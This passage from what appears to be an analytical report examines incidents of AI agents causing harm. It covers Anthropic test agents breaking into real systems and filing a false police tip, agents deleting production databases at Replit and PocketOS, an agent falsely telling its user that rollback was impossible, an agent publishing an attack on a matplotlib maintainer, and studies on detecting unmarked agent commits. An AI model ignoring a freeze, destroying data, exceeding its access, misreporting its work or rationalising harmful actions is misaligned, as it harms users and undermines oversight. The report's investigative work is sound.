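More is known about one case because Philadelphia police made a statement. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, an agent using Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police site that collects tips from the public. The agent filled in a form there, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

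The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it marked as spam in the website's records and confirmed that it had never reached police. In their statement, they pointed to the victims and grieving families behind unsolved cases and called on technology companies to stop their systems from submitting false information. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that they also complained that Anthropic had not told them for months.

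The website had kept a record of the tip, but the police didn't know that an AI agent had sent it. Anthropic's records linked the tip to Claude. Anthropic was lucky that the spam label prevented any harm to an investigation. If the website had forwarded the tip, detectives could have spent weeks on a lead that Anthropic could have withdrawn.

It's unclear whether this run was among the 481 million transcripts. If it was, the search may have missed it or classed it as less serious. Anthropic's published result would be the same in both cases.

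Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to what it calls persistence, in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The police tip doesn't fit that description very well because, from what Fortune reports, nothing was blocking the agent. It had chosen a task it should not have carried out on a real website.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

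Between July and September, Anthropic changed its explanation of the first three incidents, although the transcripts stayed the same. In July, it considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a fault in the models' own behaviour. The instructions had told the agents that they were offline, so the agents assumed that real systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic thought this assumption was arguably reasonable. It was also encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped once it realised its target was real.

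By 31 August, Anthropic blamed the models as well as its own security. Its preliminary view was that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. It still thought the test set-up had contributed, because the instructions were wrong about internet access and one fictional target had a real company's name.

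The September assessment is firmer, attributing the agents' behaviour to "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". Anthropic also withdrew its earlier claims about the models' beliefs, which it had made "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It still held that the break-ins would not have happened if the test machines had been offline.

Some of the evidence for the later view was already in the July report. It quoted the Mythos 5 agent reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuading itself that the internet was simulated. It also described the agent's efforts to get a phone number, and money to pay for one, so that it could open the accounts it needed. Anthropic said then that these efforts fell "short of ideal behavior". In September, it called the same run the most concerning of the four.

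Between the two reports, staff read the transcript more systematically. In its reasoning, the agent clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only three places, about 1% of its actions. It described the results as part of the simulation for 72% of actions and ignored the question for 27%. Five times, it responded to signs of a real system by noting that its next step would work whether or not the system was real. Anthropic also re-ran the models from points in the transcripts with altered evidence. The results gave it further reason to doubt the agents' stated beliefs and suggested that the research model had stopped partly by luck.

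The September explanation is better supported because it doesn't depend only on the agents' own account of what they believed. It also makes Anthropic's models look worse, so the company had little incentive to exaggerate it. But it is incomplete, because Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, and they found no single origin in training for the biased reasoning.

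Anthropic found one likely contributor to the model's behaviour outside the incident transcripts. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One version's training included early exercises meant to teach the model to respect boundaries, such as accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle makes a task impossible. The other version's training left these out and also penalised the model for asking unnecessary questions. Staff found the second version much more usable, and the company chose it. Anthropic now thinks leaving the exercises out was a mistake and probably made the model behave worse. An investigator with only the transcript of the PyPI attack could not have discovered this.

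Even simple details changed between reports. The September assessment first stated that the malicious package had been online for about 90 minutes and that the research model had got into several neighbouring systems. The next day, Anthropic corrected these to less than an hour and one system, in line with the July report's figures of roughly one hour and one company. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, but it said in July that it could not yet release others without exposing the affected organisations. Outsiders therefore had no transcript that would have let them catch the mistake about the research model.

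### The METR investigation

Anthropic selected the transcripts, designed both searches, used its own model to read the results and decided which cases were serious enough to report. It had asked for outside scrutiny from the start and was discussing a review with METR in July. By 9 September the two had signed an agreement covering all four incidents. It lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. This is broader access than Wijk and colleagues had at OpenAI. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

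METR does not appear to have published any findings on the incidents by early December 2026. Its other recent work on Anthropic suggests that the terms of publication will matter as much as access. Anthropic could veto or redact the text of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It removed nothing, but the reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's own report. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

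## Cases from ordinary use: deletions a session log settled, and disputes it did not

OpenAI and Anthropic developed the models they investigated and ran the tests themselves, so each already had the transcripts. In ordinary use, the records are usually scattered. A customer gives the instructions, one company supplies the agent software, another may have developed the model, and a third may host the data. After an accident, each has a reason to blame the others.

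### The Replit deletion of July 2025

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin spent more than 100 hours building an app by describing what he wanted to an AI agent from Replit, which also hosted the app and its database. According to SaaStr, the business community Lemkin founded, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, during which the agent was not to change anything, and his instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters.

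The public evidence consists mostly of screenshots of Lemkin's conversation with the agent. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* quotes the agent admitting that it had deleted the whole database without permission, and naming the command it had run, `npm run db:push`. Developers often give that name to a script that changes a database's structure to match the code. Such a script can destroy data, but investigators would need the command's output or the database's own log to confirm that it did so here.

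Replit's confirmation is stronger evidence. On 20 July its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the agent had deleted data from the production database and that this should never be possible. Replit ran both the agent and the database, so it could check what had happened, and it had a commercial reason to deny the story if its records contradicted it. Masad's post, as LatestLY quotes it, does not confirm which command the agent ran.

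The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature, which returns an app to an earlier state, could not restore the database because the agent had destroyed every version. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start documentation already described rollback as reverting database changes.

Lemkin called this a lie. He had some reason for suspicion, since TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that he had complained on 17 July that the agent was covering up faults with fake data and reports. Masad attributed the false claim to the agent's lack of access to the right internal documents. SaaStr's account lists the episode under deception but also notes the missing documentation. A session log could help decide between the two explanations. If the agent had opened a page describing rollback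 and then denied that rollback existed, deception would be a serious possibility. Nobody has published evidence of that, and ignorance is enough to explain the false claim.

The two sides disagreed more about why the agent could reach live data. SaaStr wrote that it never expected the test and live versions of the app to share one database. A Replit spokesperson told The Cyber Express, in *Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It* (2025), that developers used to have to separate the two by hand, and that Replit now did so automatically. SaaStr also complained that Replit's design gave it no way to enforce a freeze. A complete session log would show that Lemkin ordered the freeze and that the agent ignored it, but not whether Lemkin or Replit should have put a barrier between the agent and the data.

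### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database with a single request. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, gives a detailed account.

The agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It searched for an API token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses. The agent used it to tell Railway, the company that hosted the data, to delete the storage volume that held the production database. Crane says this took nine seconds.

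Crane published the command, which includes the operation name `volumeDelete` and part of the volume's identifier. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which reprinted the same command and confirmed that Railway's system had carried it out. The customer and the host therefore agree on which action did the damage.

There is less evidence that an agent took it. Abdelwahab explains that Railway's system treated the request as it would a typed command or an automated script, so Railway's records may show only that someone used PocketOS's token. The rest comes from Crane, who has not published the full session log. PocketOS and Railway both look better if an agent made the request than if a PocketOS employee did it by accident. Still, there is no particular reason to doubt Crane, who named the tool and the model within about a day and invited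 reporters to get in touch. Cursor or Anthropic might have been able to confirm the account from their records, but Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported no statement from either. Hughes-Castleberry, in *I violated every principle I was given*, was still waiting for Anthropic's reply.

Crane and Railway disagreed about permissions. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token gave full control. Abdelwahab listed several narrower kinds, including one limited to a single project and environment, and said that PocketOS's token had the broadest access available. Railway conceded that its set-up page hadn't made the choice obvious. The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, tried creating a project token and found that even the narrowest ordinary token could do anything within its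 environment, so one made for managing web addresses in production could also delete production data. Tokens could therefore be limited, contrary to Crane's claim, but PocketOS could not have created an ordinary token that could only manage web addresses.

They also gave different accounts of the backups. Crane believed the backups had been deleted with the volume, because Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups. PocketOS restored a copy that was three months old. But Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site and had recovered the data by 27 April. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Even a perfect record of the deletion in Crane's log would not have shown that the data was recoverable, because only Railway knew about the other copies.

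It's also unclear whether anyone approved the command. Crane quotes Cursor's advice that people should approve sensitive operations, but doesn't say whether Cursor asked anyone at PocketOS to approve this one. The Daily WTF assumes the company had switched such protections off, but its argument concerns connectors to outside services, and this agent sent its request with `curl`, an ordinary command-line program. The session log should show whether Cursor displayed a request for approval and who answered it.

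### What the agents' confessions are worth

Both agents wrote what the press called a confession. Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked when database queries came back empty, and Fortune (2025) quotes it calling the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". When asked why it had deleted the volume, the PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken every principle it was given. Crane treats that statement as testimony, calling it the agent "on the record, in writing".

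The Daily WTF rejects that description. It argues that a language model produces a plausible continuation of the text in front of it, and that the agent could list the broken rules because that text already contained them, along with Crane's demand for an explanation. The site adds that the agent would also confess to killing President Kennedy if given the right prompt.

This objection is mostly right, but a confession is not worthless. When someone questions an agent in the same session, its earlier tool calls are usually still in the text it works from, so it can report them accurately, much as a person could by reading the log. Replit's agent correctly reported the deletion, which it had carried out while working with Lemkin, but it was wrong about rollback, which it would have needed outside documents to know about. An investigator can use a confession as a guide to the log, but should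 not treat the two as independent evidence.

| What the agent wrote | What could check it | Public evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Replit: it deleted the production database | Tool-call record and database log | Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion |
| Replit: it ran `npm run db:push` | Tool-call record | Screenshots of the agent's own statement |
| Replit: rollback could not restore the data | Trying the rollback | False, because the rollback worked |
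| Replit: it panicked after empty query results | Tool-call record for the empty results, but nothing for panic | None beyond the agent's statement |
| PocketOS: nobody asked it to delete anything | Instructions in the session log | Crane agrees, but has not published the full log |
| PocketOS: it guessed that only staging would be affected | Written reasoning from before the command | None beyond the agent's statement |

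The last entry matters most for explaining why the agent acted. If the agent's reasoning before the deletion referred to a staging volume, it appears to have mistaken which system it was touching, but if the reasoning referred to production, the agent knowingly destroyed live data. The confession supports the first explanation, but the agent wrote it after learning, from Crane or otherwise, how badly things had gone. Reasoning written before the deletion would be better evidence, though Anthropic's later review of its own incidents shows that even this can mislead.

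In its PocketOS confession, the agent also overstated how clearly it had broken a rule. The rule it quoted forbids destructive commands in Git, the software that records changes to code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a storage volume isn't a Git command. The agent argued that deleting a volume is far worse, which is sensible, but the rule's wording didn't cover it. Crane says only that the rules the agent cited were consistent with Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's own.

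Lemkin drew a lesson from the false claim about rollback. He told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent when it said it had deleted the database, and would have found that the agent was wrong. This remark is confusing because Replit had confirmed a deletion. Lemkin may have meant that the data was not permanently lost, but someone who read only that quotation might conclude that no deletion had happened.

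### Two deletions with no public log

TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*, published on 25 September 2026, reports that Claude Code deleted 48,218 of a developer's files in 103 seconds. Its source was a Reddit post that the developer had since deleted.

SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* summarises the technical explanation. The developer had asked the agent to repair software for analysing old stock-option prices. The job included rebuilding a test environment that contained junctions, a Windows feature that makes a folder stored in one place also appear in another. The agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders, so when it deleted their contents, it deleted the live files they pointed to.

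This is a plausible way to lose a lot of files quickly. The rate was about 470 files a second, which suggests that the agent deleted whole folders with one or a few commands rather than choosing files one by one. A tool-call record would show the command and the folder it started from, and a listing of the junctions would show how it reached the live files. The exact file count suggests that the developer had some record, but it may have been a summary that the agent wrote.

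Nobody else can easily check the story. SC Media UK relied on TechRadar, and TechRadar relied on the deleted post, so the two articles amount to one source. SC Media UK's article includes no response from Anthropic. The session log would be the best evidence, but under Claude Code's default 30-day limit it may have been deleted by late October. The accident also left the project's Git history unrecoverable, and the developer had no remote backup, so an investigator would have neither the commits nor the files.

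In the case of a Swedish reality show, the parties disagree about whether an agent was involved. On 14 October 2026 the newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige* (Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*). The sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given an agent access to its server, and that nobody could recover the edit.

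*Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) reports that TV4, which broadcasts the show, moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027 and blamed human error and a failed backup. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 denied that a rogue agent had deleted the footage.

"Human error" could mean that an editor deleted the wrong folder, or that an editor gave an agent too much access, in which case both a person and an agent contributed. TV4's denial seems to exclude the second possibility. TV4 gave its explanation on the record, while the people behind the competing account are anonymous, but a server log would be much better evidence than either side's word. It could show which account deleted the files and perhaps which program it used. If an agent had been running, its session log should contain the command. If Aftonbladet's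 sources were right about the server, Mastiff holds the server log. Until someone produces it, the case shouldn't count as a deletion by an AI agent.

### The AWS outage of December 2025

Another dispute began with an outage at AWS. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’* reported in February 2026 that one AWS service had been down for 13 hours in mid-December after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. Four people familiar with the matter told the paper that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the computing resources on which the service runs.

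Amazon publicly blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of AWS permissions that a person or program can use). The company said the fault affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action.

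Both accounts could be accurate. Amazon told the Financial Times that it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", which is not a denial that Kiro made the change. The paper describes the decision to delete the environment, while Amazon explains why the system allowed it. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused the same outage, but that doesn't show that a person would have decided to delete the environment.

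Whether anyone approved the deletion is harder to settle. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default, and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. A confirmation prompt lets a person stop a particular command, whereas permissions determine which commands the system will accept. If Kiro asked and the engineer agreed, a person at least nominally approved the deletion. If the engineer had turned the prompts off, nobody reviewed that step. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests the prompts were off, but the employee was describing two outages and gave no detail about prompts.

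Kiro's session log could answer this. It should contain the engineer's request, any plan to delete the environment, and any request for approval with the reply. AWS's activity log would be less useful for telling the engineer's actions from the agent's. Employees said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions, so the log may record only the engineer's role, leaving a mixed history of human and agent actions like the one at Bashi AI. Amazon holds both logs and an internal postmortem but has published none of them, so outsiders have to choose between the accounts of anonymous employees and that of a company defending a product it sells.

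The accounts of a second incident are even less clear. Employees told the Financial Times that an AI tool had been at the centre of another recent disruption, and three of them named Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant. Amazon told the paper that "in both instances" the cause was user error and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. In a later post, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". These statements can be reconciled if the second event happened elsewhere in Amazon, or if Amazon was counting only disruptions that customers could notice. Amazon didn't explain in the post which it meant.

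Some details changed as other outlets and databases repeated the story. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, states that Kiro made "unauthorized changes". Its summary is labeled as AI-generated. The Financial Times had reported that engineers *allowed* Kiro to make changes, and Amazon complained that the engineer had too much access. Neither account supports the word "unauthorized", which matters a good deal if someone later uses the entry to count agents that exceeded their instructions.

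In March Amazon disputed another Financial Times report, this time about outages on its shopping site. Quinn (2026) mocked the company in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* for publishing two such corrections in three weeks. Amazon acknowledged that one of the outages had involved an AI tool. An engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon denied that AI-written code had caused any of the outages.

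If that account is right, a person took the harmful action on an AI tool's advice. The affected system's log would show the engineer acting normally, with no sign of the tool. Only the tool's conversation history or the engineer's own account could link the action to the tool. This reverses what sometimes happened at Bashi AI, where an agent carried out a person's decision.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

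In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to speed up matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) reports that Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected the change, which was clearly AI-generated, and that the account responded with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

The post, dated 11 February, appeared under the name MJ Rathbun. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on Shambaugh's blog, The Shamblog, describes MJ Rathbun as an AI agent "of unknown ownership" that wrote and published the post autonomously. Shambaugh saw the post as an attempt to shame a maintainer into accepting the code.

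Shambaugh could see the rejected change, the reply and the post, but not the instructions behind them. An agent might have written the post by itself, or a person might have told it to retaliate, or written the post and published it under the agent's name. Willison inferred from the reply that the agent was fairly autonomous, and the account's profile suggested it ran on OpenClaw, software for running personal AI agents. That was reasonable evidence that an agent was involved, but much weaker evidence that no person had asked for the attack.

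The operator came forward in mid-February but stayed anonymous. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software, and denied commissioning the attack or reading it before publication. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine (a simulated computer) and had its own accounts.

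The statement agrees with Shambaugh's view that the agent acted autonomously, but it doesn't strongly confirm it. An operator who had ordered the attack would have good reason to deny it, and readers can't question this operator, who is anonymous. In a later post, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, Shambaugh pointed out that the operator had not explained why the agent kept running for six days after the attack appeared. If the operator knew about the attack during those days, then a person decided to leave the agent running, whoever wrote the post. That still wouldn't show that the operator ordered it.

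If the agent's session log is complete, it could settle most of this. It would show what the operator had told the agent before 11 February, how the agent responded to the rejection, and whether the operator sent any message before the post. But the operator controlled the virtual machine and could have deleted or edited the log. An investigator could check it against records from the companies hosting the models, but the operator had switched between models from several providers. According to Shambaugh, no single company could therefore see everything the agent was doing. The investigator would have to identify the companies, obtain each one's records and put them in order.

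### Why some cases were easier to settle

Whether a person and an agent shared credentials does not fully explain which of the six cases were settled. At PocketOS the agent used a company token, yet the parties agree on what happened. The matplotlib agent had its own accounts, and doubts remain about who decided on the post. Separate accounts for agents would help in a case like the AWS outage, but an operator who controls an agent's account can still act through it.

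| Case | Access the agent used | Human approval of the harmful step | When others learned of it | Who probably holds the session log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | The app's only database, which was also the live one | Agent wrote that it had none | Lemkin posted about it within about a day | Replit, with the conversation also visible to Lemkin |
| PocketOS | A company token with full access | Not reported | Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes | PocketOS or Cursor |
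| 48,000 files | Files on the developer's machine | Not reported | Date of the loss not reported | The developer, if the log survives |
| Television edit | Involvement of an agent disputed | Not reported | A newspaper reported it weeks before the premiere | Mastiff, if an agent was involved |
| AWS | The engineer's permissions | No second person approved, and the engineer's own role is unclear | Press reports came about two months later | Amazon |
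| matplotlib | The agent's own accounts | Operator denies having approved the post | The post was public from the start | The anonymous operator |

In the Replit and PocketOS cases, the customer had watched the session or could read it soon afterwards, and wanted to make the evidence public. The host then confirmed the damage within days. In the Amazon outage, the company being criticized also held the evidence. In the matplotlib case, the person with the log was anonymous and could be worse off for releasing it. Whether a log settles a dispute therefore depends partly on who holds it and whether they would benefit from releasing it.

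In the two clearest cases, investigators mainly needed to know which command had removed the data. In the AWS and matplotlib cases, the action was fairly clear, but people disagreed about who had decided on it. Settling that usually requires the messages before the action and a record of any approval. The AWS story became public about two months after the outage, and Amazon has not said whether it still had Kiro's session log by then.

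### Why public cases favour sudden damage

Publicly reported accidents are a poor sample of the harm agents cause. A deleted database stops a business at once. Its owner knows roughly when it disappeared, can look at what was running at the time and has a strong reason to complain. Lemkin and Crane both posted on X, and the heads of Replit and Railway replied there. A customer with a smaller loss, or no audience, might have written privately to support instead.

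Slow damage is easier to miss. An agent might put the wrong tax code on a few invoices each week, or add a security flaw that nobody exploits for a year. By the time someone notices, several people and agents may have edited the same files, often in commits that don't show an agent was involved. The owner may fix the fault without asking who introduced it. Even a serious intrusion can go unnoticed, as it did at the organisations that Anthropic's agents broke into.

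Suppose, as an invented example, that agents cause 100 sudden deletions and 100 slow errors in a year, and that half of the deletions and two of the slow errors reach the press. Of the 52 public cases, 50 would be sudden, so a reader would conclude that about 96% of the harm was sudden when the true figure was 50%. Nobody has good data on the real reporting rates, so the size of the effect is unknown, but public cases probably make attribution look easier than it usually is.

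News interest can also lead to false reports of harm by agents. A failed backup at a Swedish production company would normally attract little attention abroad, but a story about an AI agent destroying a television season does. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) at least presented the claim as disputed from the first day. Databases that draw on the press can therefore miss real harm by agents while including accidents in which no agent took part.

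## How often agents' commits are marked, and whether unmarked ones can be recognised

When someone discovers a fault in a program months after it was introduced, the session logs may well be gone, leaving the commit history as the main record. Investigators can often find the commit that introduced the fault, but they usually need a mark to tell whether an agent made it, and the agent or its user may never have left one.

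### How a commit names its author

Git takes the author's name and email address from its settings on the machine where it runs, and it doesn't verify either. A coding agent usually commits by running Git in a shell on the developer's machine, so the commit carries the developer's name unless someone has set up a separate identity for the agent.

A co-author trailer is a line at the end of a commit message, such as `Co-authored-by: Claude <noreply@anthropic.com>`, that names the agent and keeps the developer as the main author. GitHub shows the co-author next to the main author. *Agentic Much?* (2026) notes that Claude Code adds a trailer by default. The trailer is ordinary text, so anyone can delete it or add it to a commit that no agent touched.

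Users can also stop an agent from marking its commits. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code lets users replace its credit line with any text, and that Cursor lets users and administrators turn off its commit trailer. Microsoft's Visual Studio Code changed its default for crediting Copilot in three consecutive releases. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues found projects whose standing instructions tell the agent never to sign commits (*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, 2026). The share of marked commits can therefore rise or fall while agent use stays the same.

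A trailer can also disappear later, when developers squash the commits in a pull request (GitHub's term for a proposed change) into a single commit in the main history. Whoever does this can edit the new commit's message, and if they drop the trailers, the main history no longer shows that an agent took part. If they keep a trailer, it applies to the whole combined change, including any commits that a person made alone.

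### How researchers search for agents

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for agents' accounts, text in commit messages, suffixes on authors' names, and configuration files. Robbes and colleagues also searched for labels on pull requests and the names of branches (separate lines of work within a repository).

| Trace | Example | Main weakness |
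|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account as author | Devin's account on GitHub | Many agents commit under the developer's name |
| Text in the commit message | A co-author trailer, or "Generated by Replit" | Users can switch it off or delete it |
| A suffix on the author's name | "(aider)" after the developer's name | Few agents add one |
| A branch name or label on a pull request | A branch whose name starts with `codex/` | It marks the whole pull request, not each commit |
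| A configuration or instruction file | `CLAUDE.md` | It shows that someone set the agent up, not which commits it made |

Searching for only one of these traces can miss nearly all of an agent's commits. Khosravani and Mockus searched both account names and message text in data up to October 2025 and found 850,157 Claude Code commits. Account names alone identified 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. The combined figure is a minimum, because neither method finds unmarked commits.

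OpenAI's Codex mostly leaves its marks on pull requests rather than commits. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that Codex commits appear under the developer's login and that fewer than 2% carry any marker. Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 Codex commits, while Robbes and colleagues got about 2.1 million matches on GitHub for branch names starting with `codex/`. Counting only commits would therefore make Codex look almost unused, while counting only pull requests would miss 79% of the Claude Code adopters that Khosravani and Mockus found through commits.

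Robbes and colleagues estimate that more than 40% of projects with some trace of a coding agent have no marked commits. Some of these projects may have set up an agent and never used it, so the share that hide their agents' work may be lower.

*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) searched author names and trailers for "claude", "cursor" or "copilot" and found 48,563 commits. This search could also match a developer named Claude, but all 500 commits that the researchers checked by hand were made by agents. This is good evidence that marks are reliable when present, but it doesn't show how many agent commits are unmarked, because every commit in the sample had a mark. Studies that use trailers to trace security flaws to agents have the same limitation.

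Asking people to mark their own work too can reduce the uncertainty. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) examines student projects that used an `Agent:` line, which names a tool or reads `none`. The study treats work with no declaration as undeclared instead of assuming that a person did it. Students can still enter `none` falsely.

### A project in which agents made every commit

In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to turn a long proof in quantum computing into code that the proof checker Lean can verify. By 24 June 2026 the project had 2,778 commits, and the team counted the marks on them.

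| How the commit appears | Commits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Under an account named after an agent | 464 | 16.7% |
| Under a person's account, with a trailer naming an agent | 324 | 11.7% |
| Under a person's account, with no agent trailer | 1,990 | 71.6% |

No commit falls into two rows, so 464 + 324 = 788 of the 2,778 commits (28.4%) carry a mark. According to Lu and colleagues, agents generated all 2,778, but someone who had only the Git history might conclude that people made the other 71.6%. At first, agent sessions ran on the developers' machines, used the Git credentials saved there, and added no trailers. The team set up agent accounts and trailers only later.

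A count of marked commits therefore gives a minimum for the agents' share. The share could be anything from 28.4% to 100% based on the commit history alone, and the 100% figure depends on the team's word. Lu and colleagues had some reason to stress the agents' role, since they were presenting a system for running them, but they also knew how the marks had gone missing and kept more than 56,000 records of model use.

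The project's code reviews had the same problem. Of 790 replies to comments on particular lines, 782 appeared under people's accounts, but agents had posted all 782. An investigator reading them would naturally assume that a developer had answered the reviewer.

The 28.4% figure depends on when this team configured its tools, so it isn't a typical rate. At Bashi AI, about 35% of the pull requests that Manji linked to agents (229 of 657) carried an explicit mark. Both teams were small and relied heavily on agents. Nobody knows the rate across all repositories, because measuring it would require knowing which unmarked commits agents had made.

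### Detecting commits without signatures

If agents' commits differed enough from people's, researchers could recognise the unmarked ones. Horikawa and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 established public repositories. The commits came from three periods: before AI coding assistants, after assistants but before agents, and June 2025 to August 2026, when agents were in use. The researchers identified four agents by their accounts and Claude Code by its trailer. They removed known bots and treated the remaining commits as human. They left out Codex because they couldn't identify its commits with these rules.

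They then deleted the trailers, tool links and product names, and trained detectors to tell agents' commits from human ones of the same period. The main detector used 39 features, including the length of the commit message, the types of file changed, the proportion of added lines, and the style and vocabulary of the code. Another used the words in the message and the code. They tested each detector only on repositories it hadn't been trained on.

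Each detector gives every commit a score, and its AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen agent commit scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would get 1. The feature-based detector reached 0.792 and the word-based one 0.859. On a smaller sample, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol did about as well as the feature-based detector without special training, so using a large general model doesn't obviously help.

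Agents made only 5.9% of the commits in the test, which makes these results less useful than they look. Suppose agents made the same share of a company's 100,000 commits, or about 5,900. The company reviews the 1% that the feature-based detector scores highest, or 1,000 commits. Precision, the share of flagged commits that are agents', is 0.316, so 316 flags are right and 684 are wrong. Recall, the share of all agent commits that the detector finds, is 0.053, so the review misses nearly 5,600 agent commits.

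Flagging more commits finds more of the agents' work, but most flags are still wrong. At the cut-off the researchers used, the word-based detector has a precision of 0.332 and a recall of 0.497. It would flag about 8,800 of the 100,000 commits, but agents would have made only about 2,900 of those flagged. It would also miss roughly half of the agents' commits.

*AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) reports a much better result for telling agents' pull requests from people's, scoring 0.89 on a measure that combines precision and recall, but it used a balanced mix of the two. Suppose a detector recognises 89% of agents' work and wrongly flags 11% of people's. In an equal mix, 89% of its flags are right. If agents do only 5.9% of the work, about 34% are right, because there is much more human work to flag by mistake.

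The detectors also respond mostly to how much an agent writes. In a typical repository, the median message was 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for humans. When Horikawa and colleagues compared Claude Code's commits only with human commits of similar size from the same repository and month, the feature-based detector's AUC fell from 0.786 to 0.543, little better than guessing. Detectors may therefore mistake a developer who explains changes at length for an agent, or miss an agent told to be brief. People's messages have also grown longer since AI assistants appeared, so this difference may shrink.

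Detectors do worse on agents they weren't trained on. When the researchers left Claude Code out of the training data and kept the cut-off chosen for other agents, the feature-based detector found only one in 200 of its commits. Performance also changes over time. A detector trained only on commits from June 2025 had an AUC for Copilot of 0.83 in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026. The dip may have happened because fewer of Copilot's messages followed its usual template during that period.

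Some of the 684 apparent mistakes may be correct because the study counts a commit as human if it has no recognised mark. Ghaleb found that at least 5% of supposedly human pull requests in a widely used dataset disclosed an agent's help. But the detectors learned from commits that agents had signed. People who remove trailers may also rewrite the messages, which would make their commits harder to detect. Horikawa and colleagues don't know which way these errors skew the results overall.

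A detector can still help decide where to look. In the worked example, a commit from the highest-scoring 1% is about five times as likely to be an agent's as one picked at random. A company investigating a fault could use the scores to choose which developers to ask first, or which session logs to save before the software deletes them. A high score would not prove that an agent made a particular commit, because about two in three flagged commits would be wrongly attributed to agents. A low score would not rule an agent out.

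Horikawa and colleagues describe a dispute of this kind. The maintainer of an open-source media player closed a pull request, judging it to be probably AI-generated. It changed 95 files, added 8,770 lines and carried no agent mark. The contributor replied that they had used AI tools only for autocompletion. A detector might well flag such a large change, but that wouldn't show whether the contributor was telling the truth. Session logs might show this, if any existed. The researchers conclude that agents should record their contribution when they commit, preferably in signed data that survives a squash.

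### What a commit leaves out

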